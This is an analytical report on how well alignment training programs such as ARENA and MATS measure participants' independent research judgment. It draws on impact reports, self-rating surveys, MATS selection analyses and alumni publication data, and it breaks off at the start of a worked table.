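# Measuring whether alignment training programs produce independent research judgment

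## What is independent research judgment, and how does it differ from execution?

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they don't. Several training programs outside universities prepare people for this work in a few weeks or months. They teach participants to write machine-learning code, run experiments and present results. Some also try to develop independent research judgment, which is harder to observe. It includes choosing a problem worth the effort, interpreting unclear results and knowing when to abandon an idea. A program can easily show that its participants produced research, but it is much harder to show that they now make good research decisions without supervision.

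ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a taught course whose eighth edition ran in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026 and was completed by 26 people. It began with an optional week on neural networks, followed by a week each on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models. In the interpretability week, participants reproduce results from well-known papers. A learner notes in Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) that the exercise notebooks and their solutions are all public, so participants can check each step. Only the capstone project in the last week and a short hackathon are largely open-ended. This emphasis on exercises with known answers fits ARENA's stated mission of providing machine-learning engineering skills, community and confidence.

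MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a research fellowship built around a mentored project. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* program page, participants in the current cohort work for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, usually submit a written research plan midway and present their results at the end. They can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months. In MATS's cohort numbering, 8.0 is a main program and 8.1 is its extension.

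How much a MATS participant decides depends on the mentor. In one cybersecurity stream of the autumn program, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the participant. A biosecurity mentor gives participants wide latitude to define a project, subject to his agreement. In the stream that Anthropic staff run, mentors pitch projects, participants may pitch their own, and the primary mentor is the main decision-maker on key milestones. When MATS surveyed its summer 2023 participants, about a quarter reported total creative control over their research direction, another quarter had picked from a list or received an assignment, and the other half fell in between. An outsider who knows only that someone completed MATS can therefore infer very little about how many decisions that person made there.

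### Judgment, execution and independence

Research judgment is the quality of the decisions a researcher makes when the right answer is not known, such as what to work on, what to try next, what a result means and when to stop. Execution is carrying out research steps once someone has decided on them, including coding, running experiments, analysis and writing. Independence means making research decisions without a supervisor directing or correcting them. A researcher can have independence or good judgment without the other, since a doctoral student who ignores all advice and spends two years on a dead end is independent but has poor judgment, while a research assistant may have very good judgment but never make the final decisions.

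Many alignment researchers call research judgment "research taste". MATS's review of its 2023 program lists taste, along with depth (mastery of a specialist field) and breadth (familiarity with the wider field), as a quality for which the program aims to "select and develop" people. Its definition of taste covers which first steps to take, which assumptions to question, which new hypotheses to consider and when to abandon a line of work. Selecting people who already have good taste and developing it during the program are very different ways to end up with alumni who have it.

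The line between judgment and execution is blurry in places. A person debugging a training run decides where to look first, and some people are far better at this than others, but it soon becomes clear whether the bug is fixed. *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (Price, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes expert problem solving as a set of specific, interlinked decisions. According to a summary in Stockholm University's *How experts solve problems*, there are 29 of these decisions, and experts across a wide range of disciplines make them. The same summary contrasts textbook problems, which are usually well defined and have a single answer, with real ones, which require further decisions. A course made of well-defined exercises can give excellent practice in some of the 29 decisions while giving no practice in the rest.

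### How people are thought to acquire it

In 2025 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who also mentors at MATS, published an account of research taste that alignment newcomers can use as a guide. He defines taste to include choosing a problem, which is its most visible part, and every open-ended decision that follows, such as which anomaly to examine more closely, which experiment will distinguish between two explanations, and what the central claim of a messy set of findings is. In his account, taste draws on quick intuition, explicit knowledge of the domain, a sense of which problems matter to the field, and enough conviction to persist through setbacks. He warns that novices tend to gain conviction well before their intuitions justify it.

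Nanda thinks that talent matters but that people mostly learn taste, and he explains the slowness of the learning by the scarcity of feedback. Skills differ in how soon a researcher finds out whether a choice was right:

| Time until feedback | Skills in Nanda's account |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; reading a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up |
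| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue or change course; spotting a bad idea without first trying it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

A ten-week program at 40 hours a week provides 400 working hours. That is enough for up to 200 rounds of practice at a skill with a two-hour feedback loop, but only five at a skill with a two-week loop and not one full round at a skill with a three-month loop. If Nanda is right, such a program should improve execution a good deal and the choice of problems hardly at all, unless something speeds up the feedback.

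Participants can practice research judgment by predicting what a mentor will advise, comparing the prediction with the actual advice and studying the difference. This plausibly gives them many more lessons than waiting for projects to succeed or fail. But it first trains them to agree with the mentor, so a participant who has learned to predict the mentor will also be wrong where the mentor is wrong.

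A former MATS participant who interviewed Nanda, Lauro Langosco and a third researcher reached a similar view, but limited taste to picking likely hypotheses and informative experiments. The participant treated caution about one's own results as a separate skill, which the interviewees suggested many people learn from a single round of peer review or have from the start. Nanda includes this caution in taste and thinks its subtler forms, such as noticing that a result does not support the claim, develop slowly. The two accounts therefore lead to different expectations about whether someone could learn to read an ambiguous result in ten weeks.

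The interview-based account also explains why small differences in taste could matter so much. If a proof takes four steps and a researcher picks the right move 80% of the time, an attempt succeeds 41% of the time (0.8⁴). At 60% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. The account gives a rough estimate of how much faster mentoring provides feedback than experiments do. A large experiment may take a month to test one idea, while an experienced researcher can comment on ten ideas in an hour, which is about 7,000 times faster.

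Both accounts rest on the experience of people who have done or supervised research, not on measurement. They are also not independent, since Nanda was one of the interviewees. They are best read as hypotheses about what a program could teach.

### One project, eight decisions

One hypothetical project is about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. A language model answers a set of factual questions correctly, but switches to a wrong answer on some of them when the user suggests one. A participant wants to know whether a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, can detect the switch before the answer appears.

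The first probe is right 94% of the time, but it responds largely to the presence of any suggestion from the user, correct or not. When that effect is removed, its accuracy falls to 71%. One layer of the network behaves oddly, and the results from a second model are unclear. The finished paper reports a partial signal in one model.

| Decision | Who made it | What a reader of the paper could learn about that |
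|---|---|---|
| Study sycophancy with probes | Mentor, who offered the project | Nothing; the introduction gives the motivation without its origin |
| Which model and questions to use | Participant | Nothing; the methods section lists both |
| Start with a simple probe | Mentor; the participant preferred a more elaborate method | Nothing; the rejected method does not appear |
| Whether 94% means success | Mentor, who doubted it; the participant was ready to write up | Nothing; the doubt appears already resolved |
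| Which control would settle the doubt | Participant | Nothing; the control is the best idea in the paper, and it could be anyone's |
| Whether to pursue the odd layer | Mentor, who said no | Nothing; work that nobody did leaves no trace |
| When to stop work on the second model | Mentor | Nothing; at most the limitations mention that model |
| How strong a claim to make | Mentor, who narrowed the participant's draft | Nothing; only the narrow claim survives |

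The participant made two of the eight decisions, and one of them was excellent. Other pairs could divide the decisions differently on the same project. In one version, the participant arrives with the question, distrusts the 94% without prompting, designs the control, leaves the odd layer alone and stops in time, while the mentor spends the weekly hour listening. In another, the mentor dictates all eight decisions and the participant carries them out. The experiments, figures and text can be identical in all three cases. A statement of contributions would help a little, but many pairs could write "both authors designed the experiments" in good faith.

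Supervision also hides differences between people. Suppose one participant makes good decisions 70% of the time and another 90% of the time, and a project needs eight good decisions to succeed. If the decisions are independent, the weaker participant working alone succeeds in 6% of projects and the stronger in 43%. With a mentor who catches and corrects four out of five bad decisions, their success rates rise to 61% and 85%. A sevenfold difference in what they can do alone shrinks to a 1.4-fold difference in what they publish. These figures are made up, but any mentor who corrects mistakes will narrow the gap in this way, and correcting mistakes is much of what good mentors do.

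### What a measurement has to show

Evidence that a program builds independent judgment must show that the participant made the decisions. In the example, this would require either a record made at the time, such as notes of each meeting that give the participant's proposal before the mentor's reply, or a task with no mentor. A proposal that the participant made and the mentor approved is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mentor would have stepped in if the proposal had been poor.

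It also has to establish that the decisions were good. Outcomes are an unreliable guide because a well-chosen experiment can find nothing and a careless one can lead to a discovery. The mentor's approval is also unreliable, because mentors disagree with one another and are sometimes wrong. A better standard might be the verdict of several experts who see only what the participant knew at the time, or the answer to a problem that has since been resolved. Direct tests of judgment are meant to provide such a standard.

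Finally, the program must have improved the decisions. A person who judges well after MATS may have judged just as well before it, or may have improved by doing ten weeks of research that they could have done elsewhere.

Evidence can meet one of these demands without addressing the others. A brilliant solo project by an alumnus shows independence and perhaps quality, but not what the program contributed. ARENA and MATS both report a rise in participants' confidence, which is relevant to change over time, but confidence in a skill is not the same as the quality of decisions.

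### The statistics

Much of the later evidence consists of correlations, which show how closely two measures move together on a scale from −1 to 1. If five participants score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a test, and their mentors later rank them 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, the correlation is 0.8. At 0, the test would not help predict the ranks. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so with a correlation of 0.5, the prediction accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

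When the outcome is a yes or no, such as admission, analysts often use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a measure ranks a random success above a random failure. Suppose three successes score 9, 7 and 4, and two failures score 6 and 3. The success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Ranking people at random would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

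Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree, for example when two reviewers score the same research plan. Noisy measures weaken correlations. If judgment and later success truly correlate at 0.6, and the available measure of each has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between the measures is only 0.3 (0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5)). A weak correlation can therefore mean a weak relationship or poor measures. High reliability does not prove validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures the intended quality. Two reviewers who both reward fluent prose will agree closely, but their scores will reflect writing quality rather than research judgment.

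Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation that occurs when only people already selected for high scores are observed. It matters a great deal for programs that admit few applicants. Suppose a large applicant pool is spread evenly over coding scores from 1 to 5 and judgment scores from 1 to 5, and the two are unrelated. Later performance is the sum of the two scores plus luck, which accounts for half the variation in performance. Across the whole pool, judgment correlates with performance at 0.50. If a program admits only applicants whose scores add up to at least 8, which is 24% of the pool, the correlation among those admitted is 0.17. Judgment still affects performance as much as before, but the people admitted with low judgment scores all have high coding scores to compensate.

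*Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) reports simulations of this kind for physics graduate schools admitting 23% of a cohort. In these simulations, selection combined with badly weighted admissions criteria can push such correlations close to zero or below it.

The pattern may already be visible at MATS. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned set of 31 statistical analyses dated 10 May, includes a test of how well a composite score from the summer 2026 admissions predicted whether any mentor's stream would rank an applicant. The score had an AUC of 0.82 across the whole pool and 0.68 among applicants who reached the final stage. Part of the higher figure arises because the score helped decide who reached that stage.

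A selection effect is a difference between alumni and others that existed before the program, because of who applied and who was admitted. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the program. Suppose 60% of a program's alumni work in alignment two years later, compared with 20% of the people it rejected. The gap is 40 percentage points. If 50% of the alumni would have found such work anyway, the program's effect is 10 points and selection accounts for the other 30. Nobody can observe that 50%, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison group of similar people who did not take part, measured in the same way.

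When asked what they might have done in the summer of 2023 without the program, half of the participants in MATS chose independent research as one of their answers. Independent research is itself practice in making decisions without a supervisor.

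## What do the programs' impact reports measure?

Training programs' impact reports mostly cover how much participants liked the program, how skilled they feel and what jobs they found. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited the public claims of 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR, PIBBSS, ERA, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows program. The auditor used an AI system to find and extract the claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

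None of the 17 programs had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants, matched controls or people turned away by lottery. Programs that mentioned what participants would have done without the program had asked the participants themselves to estimate it. No program had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two published caveats next to their headline figure, and one gave the full cost of each outcome.

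If a program reports survey results without the response rate, readers can't tell how well those results represent all alumni. Suppose a program has 100 alumni, 50 of them answer a survey, and 40 of those work in AI safety. The program can truthfully report that 80% of respondents work in the field, but the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Alumni who work in the field are probably more likely to answer, so the true share is likely below 80%.

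Some of the strongest claims had the least supporting detail. LASR Labs had published no impact report, and its claim that 90% of alumni work in AI safety or security appeared only in recruitment posts. BlueDot Impact claimed that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define such a role or give the number of graduates.

AI Safety Camp was the only program to have commissioned an outside evaluation and published it in full, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. The assessors cautioned that the camp attracts people already interested in the field, so those who became much more active afterwards might have done so without it. A MATS staff member, replying to the audit, suggested that the camp commissioned the evaluation because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had less reason to do so. He also wrote that Coefficient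 Giving, a large funder of the field, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and never shared the investigations. Better evidence may therefore exist that outsiders cannot assess.

### Why there are no comparison groups

The auditor concedes there is a case for not evaluating the programs. They are young and small, most last less than six months, and the people who run them generally have no training in evaluation. If very capable AI is only a few years away, measurement takes scarce time that they could spend training researchers.

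The MATS staff member made a stronger version of this argument. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters. Admitting people by lottery would give some mentors weaker participants than they would have chosen. The mentors are unpaid volunteers, and good ones are harder to find than good participants. He also said MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, which it can do even if most of them would have got there eventually. The program's most important results, such as new research organizations, tend to appear 6 to 18 months after it ends, which he considers a long time to wait for an answer.

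This is a reasonable argument against a lottery but a weak one against the auditor's recommendation, which is to look up what happened to people the program has already rejected. Programs already hold application scores, and many careers are visible on public profiles. An analyst could compare applicants just above the admission threshold with those just below it, without changing any cohort or assigning anyone to an unwilling mentor. Cohorts are small, with 12 to 16 people at LASR Labs and about 30 at ARENA, so the auditor would pool data from several programs.

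The audit prompted ML4Good, another training program, to publish an impact assessment it had shown only to funders. ML4Good plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort. But one person who has worked on its admissions doubted that a comparison near the admissions threshold would capture what matters most. He thinks the program exists mainly for the best three participants in a cohort of about 15, and none of them would be near the threshold.

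The choice of outcome is a bigger problem for measuring research judgment. The auditor proposes to measure whether people work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary outcome. A person with strong execution and a good supervisor can achieve both without independent judgment. Such a study might find that a program doubles the number of people who enter the field, but not whether any of them became better at choosing problems. A comparison group is useful here only if the study measures judgment in both groups.

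### What ARENA set out to measure

ARENA has published the fullest series of reports, and an early one came closest to addressing independent research. *ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, describes a six-week course with three goals: technical skill, faster entry into alignment careers, and better "inside views", meaning participants' own opinions about different approaches to alignment. Judging well which approaches are promising is a large part of choosing a problem.

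They assessed this third goal with an exit survey that asked how participants' views had changed. They acknowledge that success is hard to measure because there isn't really a correct belief to compare the answers with. A survey can show that someone changed their mind about interpretability, but the new opinion may be no better than the old one.

In the exit survey, participants also rated their agreement with the statement that, after the capstone project, they had a clearer idea of what independent research looks like and felt better prepared for it. Nine people strongly agreed, three agreed and three were neutral. The statement combines two claims that may not both be true of the same person. Someone who has just discovered how hard independent research is may have a much clearer idea of it but feel less prepared.

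The capstone projects may be better evidence. O'Rourke and McDougall expected a successful project to show that participants understood the material well enough to work on it unsupervised. They describe four that impressed them. One team automated a way of getting language models to adopt harmful personas and tested it across 43 categories of misuse. Another studied why a network trained to solve mazes pursued the wrong goal.

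Three of the four project descriptions list mentors, and most participants also spoke individually with the researcher Joseph Bloom about their capstone and independent research. The maze team studied a network that other researchers had already investigated, and a team looking for signs of truthfulness inside a model used an existing method. These choices are sensible for a short project, but they mean that some of the important decisions had been made before the participants began. It isn't clear from the descriptions who made the others.

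Several participants continued their capstones long after the course ended, though nobody required them to. This is some evidence of independence but weaker evidence of judgment, since judgment includes knowing when to stop, and some of those projects may not have been worth the extra months.

ARENA's organizers recognized that they needed a better measure and proposed standard reporting requirements for future capstones so that they could "test for independent research skill". They would have scored each project on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and replicability, and engineering practice. Because these scores would have rated the finished project, they would still have reflected any help from mentors. An originality score could have been informative if combined with a record of who proposed each idea, but ARENA's reports on its fourth to seventh editions include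 no capstone scores.

The goals had changed by ARENA 4.0, which ran in autumn 2024. Its four success criteria were finding strong participants, improving their machine-learning skills, integrating them into the AI safety community and speeding up their move into the field. Later editions kept these criteria almost word for word. Participants' own views of alignment research were no longer a separate goal. ARENA described the capstone as a chance to consolidate the material, explore a topic and get a taste of real research.

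ARENA does not measure judgment, and it can meet all four of its criteria without improving anyone's judgment. Faulting it for this would be unfair, since judgment is not part of its stated mission. Its organizers have long expected other programs to develop it, and O'Rourke and McDougall hoped that participants would go on to MATS or a similar fellowship to develop as independent researchers.

### Self-rated skills

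ARENA's main evidence of learning is what participants say about their own ability. In the fourth edition, it asked them how confident they were in specific tasks. The averages were 5.64 out of 7 for interpretability tasks, 5.44 for reinforcement learning and 6.0 for designing evaluations of language models. The cohort included ten people with more than four years' experience as software engineers, and ARENA asked for ratings only at the end of the course, so the averages can't show how much anyone learned.

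ARENA 5.0, in spring 2025, added the missing baseline by having participants rate their skills out of 10 before the first day and again on the last. Average self-ratings rose from 3.4 to 6.1 in interpretability, from 3.2 to 6.4 in reinforcement learning and from 3.9 to 7.5 in evaluations. The next three editions had similar results, with average gains of 2.4 to 3.6 points in each subject.

Such comparisons assume that a participant means the same thing by "4 out of 10" on both occasions, which is doubtful after five weeks of learning about the subject. Suppose a participant gives herself a 5 at the start, discovers during the course that she was really at 2, and finishes at 6. She has gained four points, but the survey records a gain of one. Participants in ARENA 6.0 raised this problem, and ARENA acknowledged that its figures might understate what they had learned. Such figures could also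 overstate learning, because people who have enjoyed a free course and worked hard at it may want to believe that they improved, and they know which answer the organizers hope for.

ARENA then tried to find out how large the problem was. At the end of ARENA 7.0, in February 2026, it asked participants how accurately they had judged their knowledge five weeks earlier. About equal numbers said they had overestimated it, underestimated it or judged it correctly. In the eighth edition, most said their first rating had been broadly accurate, a sizeable minority said they had rated themselves too low, and two said they had rated themselves too high. These answers are reassuring if accurate, but they are self-assessments too.

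The ratings become more interesting when questions about whole subjects are set beside questions about particular tasks:

- In the fifth edition, interpretability as a whole rose by 2.7 points, and identifying circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation) rose by 4.0.
- In the seventh, the gains were 3.3 and 4.5 points.
- In the eighth, reinforcement learning as a whole rose by 3.0 points, and building one standard type of agent, a DQN, rose by 4.6.

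Participants seem to become very confident about the tasks they practiced and moderately confident about the wider field. This is expected from a course built on exercises with known answers. It may also mean that participants see a difference between completing the exercises and being good at the subject, although the surveys don't show what they thought they still lacked.

A test could replace some of this guesswork. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and it could give participants a comparable one on the last day or ask them to build a DQN agent without help. Either would be better evidence than a confidence rating that participants can carry out technical work, but it wouldn't show whether they know when a DQN agent is worth building.

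ARENA sometimes claims more than its ratings can support. Its reports on the fifth, sixth and seventh editions describe participants as "capable of contributing to interpretability research either independently or collaboratively" after one week on the subject. Its evidence is the rise in participants' self-rated skill and confidence about circuits. Some participants may well have been capable of it, including those who were alignment researchers before they arrived, but nobody tested whether they could do the research alone.

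ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the same material without the course. Across the fourth to eighth editions, the average estimates ranged from 9.3 to 10.8 weeks, compared with four or five weeks in the program. One participant in the eighth edition thought the structure and motivation mattered more than the speed, because the learning would not have happened without them. That is a plausible benefit, but it concerns how much people learn rather than how well they decide.

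### Satisfaction, capstones and jobs

Participants enjoy ARENA a great deal, with average overall enjoyment ratings of 9.1 out of 10 in the fourth edition, 9.3 in the fifth, 8.9 in the sixth, 9.7 in the seventh and 8.8 in the eighth. Enjoyment does not closely track even self-rated learning. The eighth edition had the lowest enjoyment rating of the five, but its average self-rated gain across the three main subjects was 3.1 points, almost the same as the seventh's 3.2. The sixth edition was rated about as enjoyable as the eighth but had a gain of only 2.6 points. Five editions are too few to establish a pattern, but they give no reason to treat enjoyment as a sign of skill, let alone judgment.

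ARENA also asked participants an open question about the most valuable thing they had gained. In the seventh edition, it counted 46 themes in the replies of 29 people. Fourteen concerned machine-learning knowledge, 12 personal connections, 12 confidence to take on technical work and only two the capstone. In the sixth edition, the capstone accounted for three mentions out of 46. One participant in the fifth edition reported gaining "a bit more research taste" and credited conversations about different research paths. This is only one comment, but it fits Nanda's view that people can learn taste by comparing their opinions with those of others.

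The capstone may score poorly here because participants have only one week for it, and that week also includes career talks and meetings. Some participants in the sixth, seventh and eighth editions wanted more time for it. If Nanda is right about feedback times, a project of a few days gives practice in choosing experiments but little chance to learn whether the choices were good.

ARENA's job figures also need careful reading because they include positions that participants had accepted before the course began, which the course can't have caused. At the end of the fourth edition, four of 33 participants had full-time roles in AI safety that were due to start within four months. In the fifth, eight of 28 had confirmed positions, but most had accepted them before the course and came to ARENA to prepare. In the eighth, six of 26 had confirmed positions, and ARENA states that all six had been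 agreed before the start. Two other participants in the eighth edition were in hiring processes that came about directly because they were at ARENA or in its shared office, which is better evidence of the course's influence.

ARENA's candor about this is useful, and some of the audited programs give far less detail. But its surveys end on the last day, before participants have had to work without teaching assistants, partners and a timetable. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact participants after about six months to ask whether their skills and connections had helped at work, but the reports on the later editions rely on surveys from the start and end of the course. A similar follow-up could cover the decisions alumni now make on their own.

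### Who supplies the data

MATS mentors rate the participants they supervise, which gives MATS a kind of evidence that ARENA lacks. MATS describes its purpose as expanding the talent pipeline for AI safety research, so research ability is more central to its aims than to ARENA's. One part of the May 2026 analysis, *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, lists the four qualities that mentors rate: domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission. The list does not name research judgment. MATS also surveys its alumni about their jobs and publications.

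The table compares these programs with three others whose public claims appeared in the audit. If the audit did not quote a program's official aim, the second column gives the outcome the program claims.

| Program | Stated aim or claimed outcome | What was measured | Who supplied the data | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 2.0 | Technical skill, alignment careers, participants' own views of alignment approaches | Survey ratings and next career steps; capstones described but not scored | Participants and staff | None |
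| ARENA 4.0 to 8.0 | Machine-learning skills, community and a faster move into AI safety | Confidence in the skills taught, enjoyment, job offers and plans | Participants | None |
| MATS | A larger supply of AI safety researchers | Ratings during the program; later jobs and publications | Mentors, and alumni who answered a survey | None |
| AI Safety Camp | More people active in AI safety research | Changes in research activity | Arb Research, an outside assessor | None |
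| BlueDot Impact | Graduates in "impactful roles" | Share in such roles within six months (25%) | Not stated | None |
| LASR Labs | Alumni working in AI safety or security | Share in such work (90%) | The program, in recruitment posts | None |

None of these programs reports a direct measure of the decisions participants make without supervision. The MATS ratings come closest because mentors see at least some of a participant's decisions as they happen, but the mentors may have corrected those decisions.

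### The May 2026 analysis of MATS

Much of the detailed evidence about MATS comes from *MATS fellow selection*, the May 2026 set of analyses. It draws on applications from cohorts 6.0 to 10.0, mentor ratings, reviewers' scores for research plans, alumni publications and an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. No other public source on these programs has comparable data about individual participants, so the analyses are valuable but hard to check.

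It is unclear who wrote the analysis. The writer uses "I" without giving a name, but had access to anonymized internal records and makes recommendations for the autumn 2026 admissions, which suggests someone working for MATS or with its cooperation. Phrases such as "saved to project memory" suggest that an AI coding assistant did part of the work, although the site doesn't say so. There is no sign of peer review. MATS does not appear to have publicly acknowledged, corrected or updated the analysis, so it is unclear whether it stands behind the results.

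The writer wanted to improve admissions, so most of the analyses are about which applicants mentors choose and which of them later receive high ratings. Even perfect answers to both questions would not show whether the program improved anybody. Mentor ratings are available only for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, because cohort 10.0 had just started.

Several of the samples are small, and the writer warns against relying on a result from a single cohort. The writer considers the analyses of one mentor's stream, a take-home test and applicants' references especially fragile. The warning matters because the writer did not correct for the number of relationships tested. If an analyst tests 100 relationships that don't exist and uses the usual 95% standard, about five will look real by chance. The writer relies instead on whether a result recurs across cohorts, which is a sensible safeguard but is unavailable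 for questions that only one cohort can answer.

The writer also discloses problems with the data. Some people appeared more than once in a cohort's records. An error in the 10.0 application form swapped two sets of follow-up questions about applicants' experience in AI safety. A software bug would have emptied the column recording which applicants the mentors' streams had ranked, but the writer caught it before the analysis ran. The alumni survey was voluntary, and the writer thinks it overrepresents successful and engaged alumni.

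Readers have to find other errors themselves, such as places where a written summary contradicts the numbers it summarizes. The front page gives about 25% as the most variation in mentor ratings that application data can explain, but two of the three figures listed directly below are higher (8% for cohort 7.0, 34% for 8.0 and 26% for 9.0).

A clearer case is *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Its summary says that a growing share of applicants have a bachelor's as their highest degree, but the table above it shows that share falling from 44% in cohort 6.0 to 35% in 10.0. The summary also describes a modest decline in applicants with doctorates, but in the table their share rose from 20% to 28% between cohorts 6.0 and 9.0, then dropped to 8% in 10.0.

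The tables are more reliable than the summaries, but they also need checking. In the same table, the education levels for the four earlier cohorts each add up to between 98% and 101%, as they should after rounding. For cohort 10.0 they add up to only 75%, so a quarter of the applicants are missing from the breakdown. The sudden fall in doctorates may mean that many of the missing applicants had one.

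## Do alumni publications show judgment?

Outsiders can check publications more easily than any other result of these programs. MATS uses them to attract applicants. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* credits 446 participants with more than 150 papers, over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each. These papers prove that somebody finished the projects, but a paper rarely reveals who made the decisions behind it, as the sycophancy example showed.

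*Applying to MATS* describes most participants' projects as independent, but says that participants typically settle the scope with their mentor in the first weeks. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, research managers meet most participants and mentors weekly and also help with research strategy. The participant, mentor and research manager may therefore all have shaped a decision that a published paper presents as its authors' own.

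A missing paper is no easier to interpret. Suppose two participants discover in week six that their ideas don't work. One drops the idea and starts on a better question but doesn't finish before the program ends. The other runs three more experiments, finds a marginal effect and publishes it. The first participant showed better judgment about when to stop, but only the second adds to the publication count.

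### The MATS publication tracker

The May 2026 MATS analysis uses a tracker of alumni papers and citations with 584 entries for cohorts 5.0 to 9.0. Two sections of the analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?* and *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, group results by each person's latest cohort. Someone who took part in 6.0 and then in its extension, 6.1, appears only under 6.1, so the row for 6.0 contains only people who did not continue.

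| Latest cohort | People | At least one paper | Median papers | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 54% | 1 | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 76% | 1 | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 62% | 1 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 94% | 3 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 70% | 2 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 80% | 2 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 48% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 63% | 1 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 14% | 0 | 2.2 |

Recent cohorts have much lower publication rates, and the analysis attributes most of the decline to their having had less time to publish. Alumni of 6.0 had about two years, and those of 9.0 had about six months. Cohort 9.0 also has no separate row for its extension, so its 14% publication rate covers people who may still be working on their first paper. With the main program and extension combined, 76% of cohort 6 and 77% of cohort 7 had published, compared with 59% of cohort 8. A fairer comparison would count the papers each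 cohort published within the same period after the program, such as 12 months.

Citation counts depend even more on elapsed time, and a few papers can dominate them. The mean citation count for 9.0 is more than twice that for 8.0, although a much smaller share of 9.0's members had published. The counts also contain small errors. One table lists 12 published alumni from 9.0, and another on the same page lists 13.

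In every cohort, people who did the extension were more likely to have a paper, by 22, 32, 10 and 15 percentage points. The extension gives participants more time, continued mentoring and usually an office, but the gap may also reflect who takes part. MATS's *Winter 2024* page describes the extension as open to people who showed "strong research potential", and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied. With so few rejections, who applies may matter more than whom MATS accepts. A participant with a promising half-finished paper has more reason to apply than one with a job offer from a company that rarely publishes.

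Comparing cohort 6 members who did the extension with those who did not tells us little about whether it helped them publish. Of the cohort's 75 members, 57 published, including 31 of the 33 who did the extension and 26 of the 42 who did not. If the two groups would otherwise have published at the same rate, the extension raised its participants' rate by 32 points. But the figures would be the same if the extension had no effect and 31 of its participants would have published anyway.

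In the later cohorts, the gap could also be due to chance. A simple 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 15 to 49 points in cohort 6, but the intervals for cohort 7 (−11 to 31) and cohort 8 (−9 to 39) include zero. The share of people who did not continue also fell, from 56% of cohort 6 to 22% of cohort 8. Application data predict moderately well who will publish, so some of the differences between alumni probably existed before the program.

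Even if a program leads participants to publish more, that would not show that it improves their independent judgment, because the extra papers may result from more supervision. In the Anthropic stream, for example, participants often receive funding and further mentoring to complete their project, which MATS describes as "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper".

### Signs of independence in a publication record

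Later papers are better evidence of judgment than the one from the program, especially if the mentor is not an author. The European Research Council, which funds early-career researchers, looks for one or a few publications without the applicant's PhD supervisor. In *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019) object that supervisors who know the rule can leave their names off. They also found that some applicants listed papers written without their main supervisor but with a co-supervisor. Similarly, a MATS alumnus could publish without the original mentor but with a new manager who chose the research question.

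When alumni publish on a topic outside their mentor's agenda, it is harder to attribute the choice of topic to the mentor's help. But a new employer may have assigned the topic. And if the mentor is working on the most promising problem in the field, a researcher with good judgment should probably stay with it.

In machine learning, the last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised the work. An alumnus listed last has probably started to make decisions for others, although some senior authors contribute mainly money or management. Few people reach this stage within two years. A sole author had no co-author to make the decisions, but may have had plenty of advice. Van den Besselaar and Sandström doubt that sole authorship is a useful test now that so few people can do research alone.

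These signs concern independence rather than the quality of decisions. It is better evidence of quality when another team builds on the work, because that team has risked its own time on the idea. A citation in a list of related work is much weaker evidence, and papers on popular topics or with famous co-authors get many such citations. The most convincing case would be an alumnus who chose a question without a mentor and produced a method that unrelated teams now use.

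### An indicator of independence

Van den Besselaar and Sandström proposed to combine four measures in a single score:

score = [(1 − C) + K + P + 2T] / 4

C and K describe the supervisor's position in the researcher's network of co-authors. C is the supervisor's eigenvector centrality, which is high when the supervisor has written with many of the researcher's co-authors, particularly the best-connected ones. K is the supervisor's clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among the supervisor's contacts in the network who have also written together. A high K suggests that the supervisor belongs to one closed group and the researcher also has co-authors in other groups. P is the share of the researcher's papers written without the supervisor. T is the share of the researcher's topics in which the supervisor has not been active. A topic is a cluster of papers that cite similar literature.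 T counts double because it only ranged from 0 to 0.5 in the study's data.

The table applies the formula to two invented MATS alumni, Lena and Omar, with the mentor in the role of supervisor.

| | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
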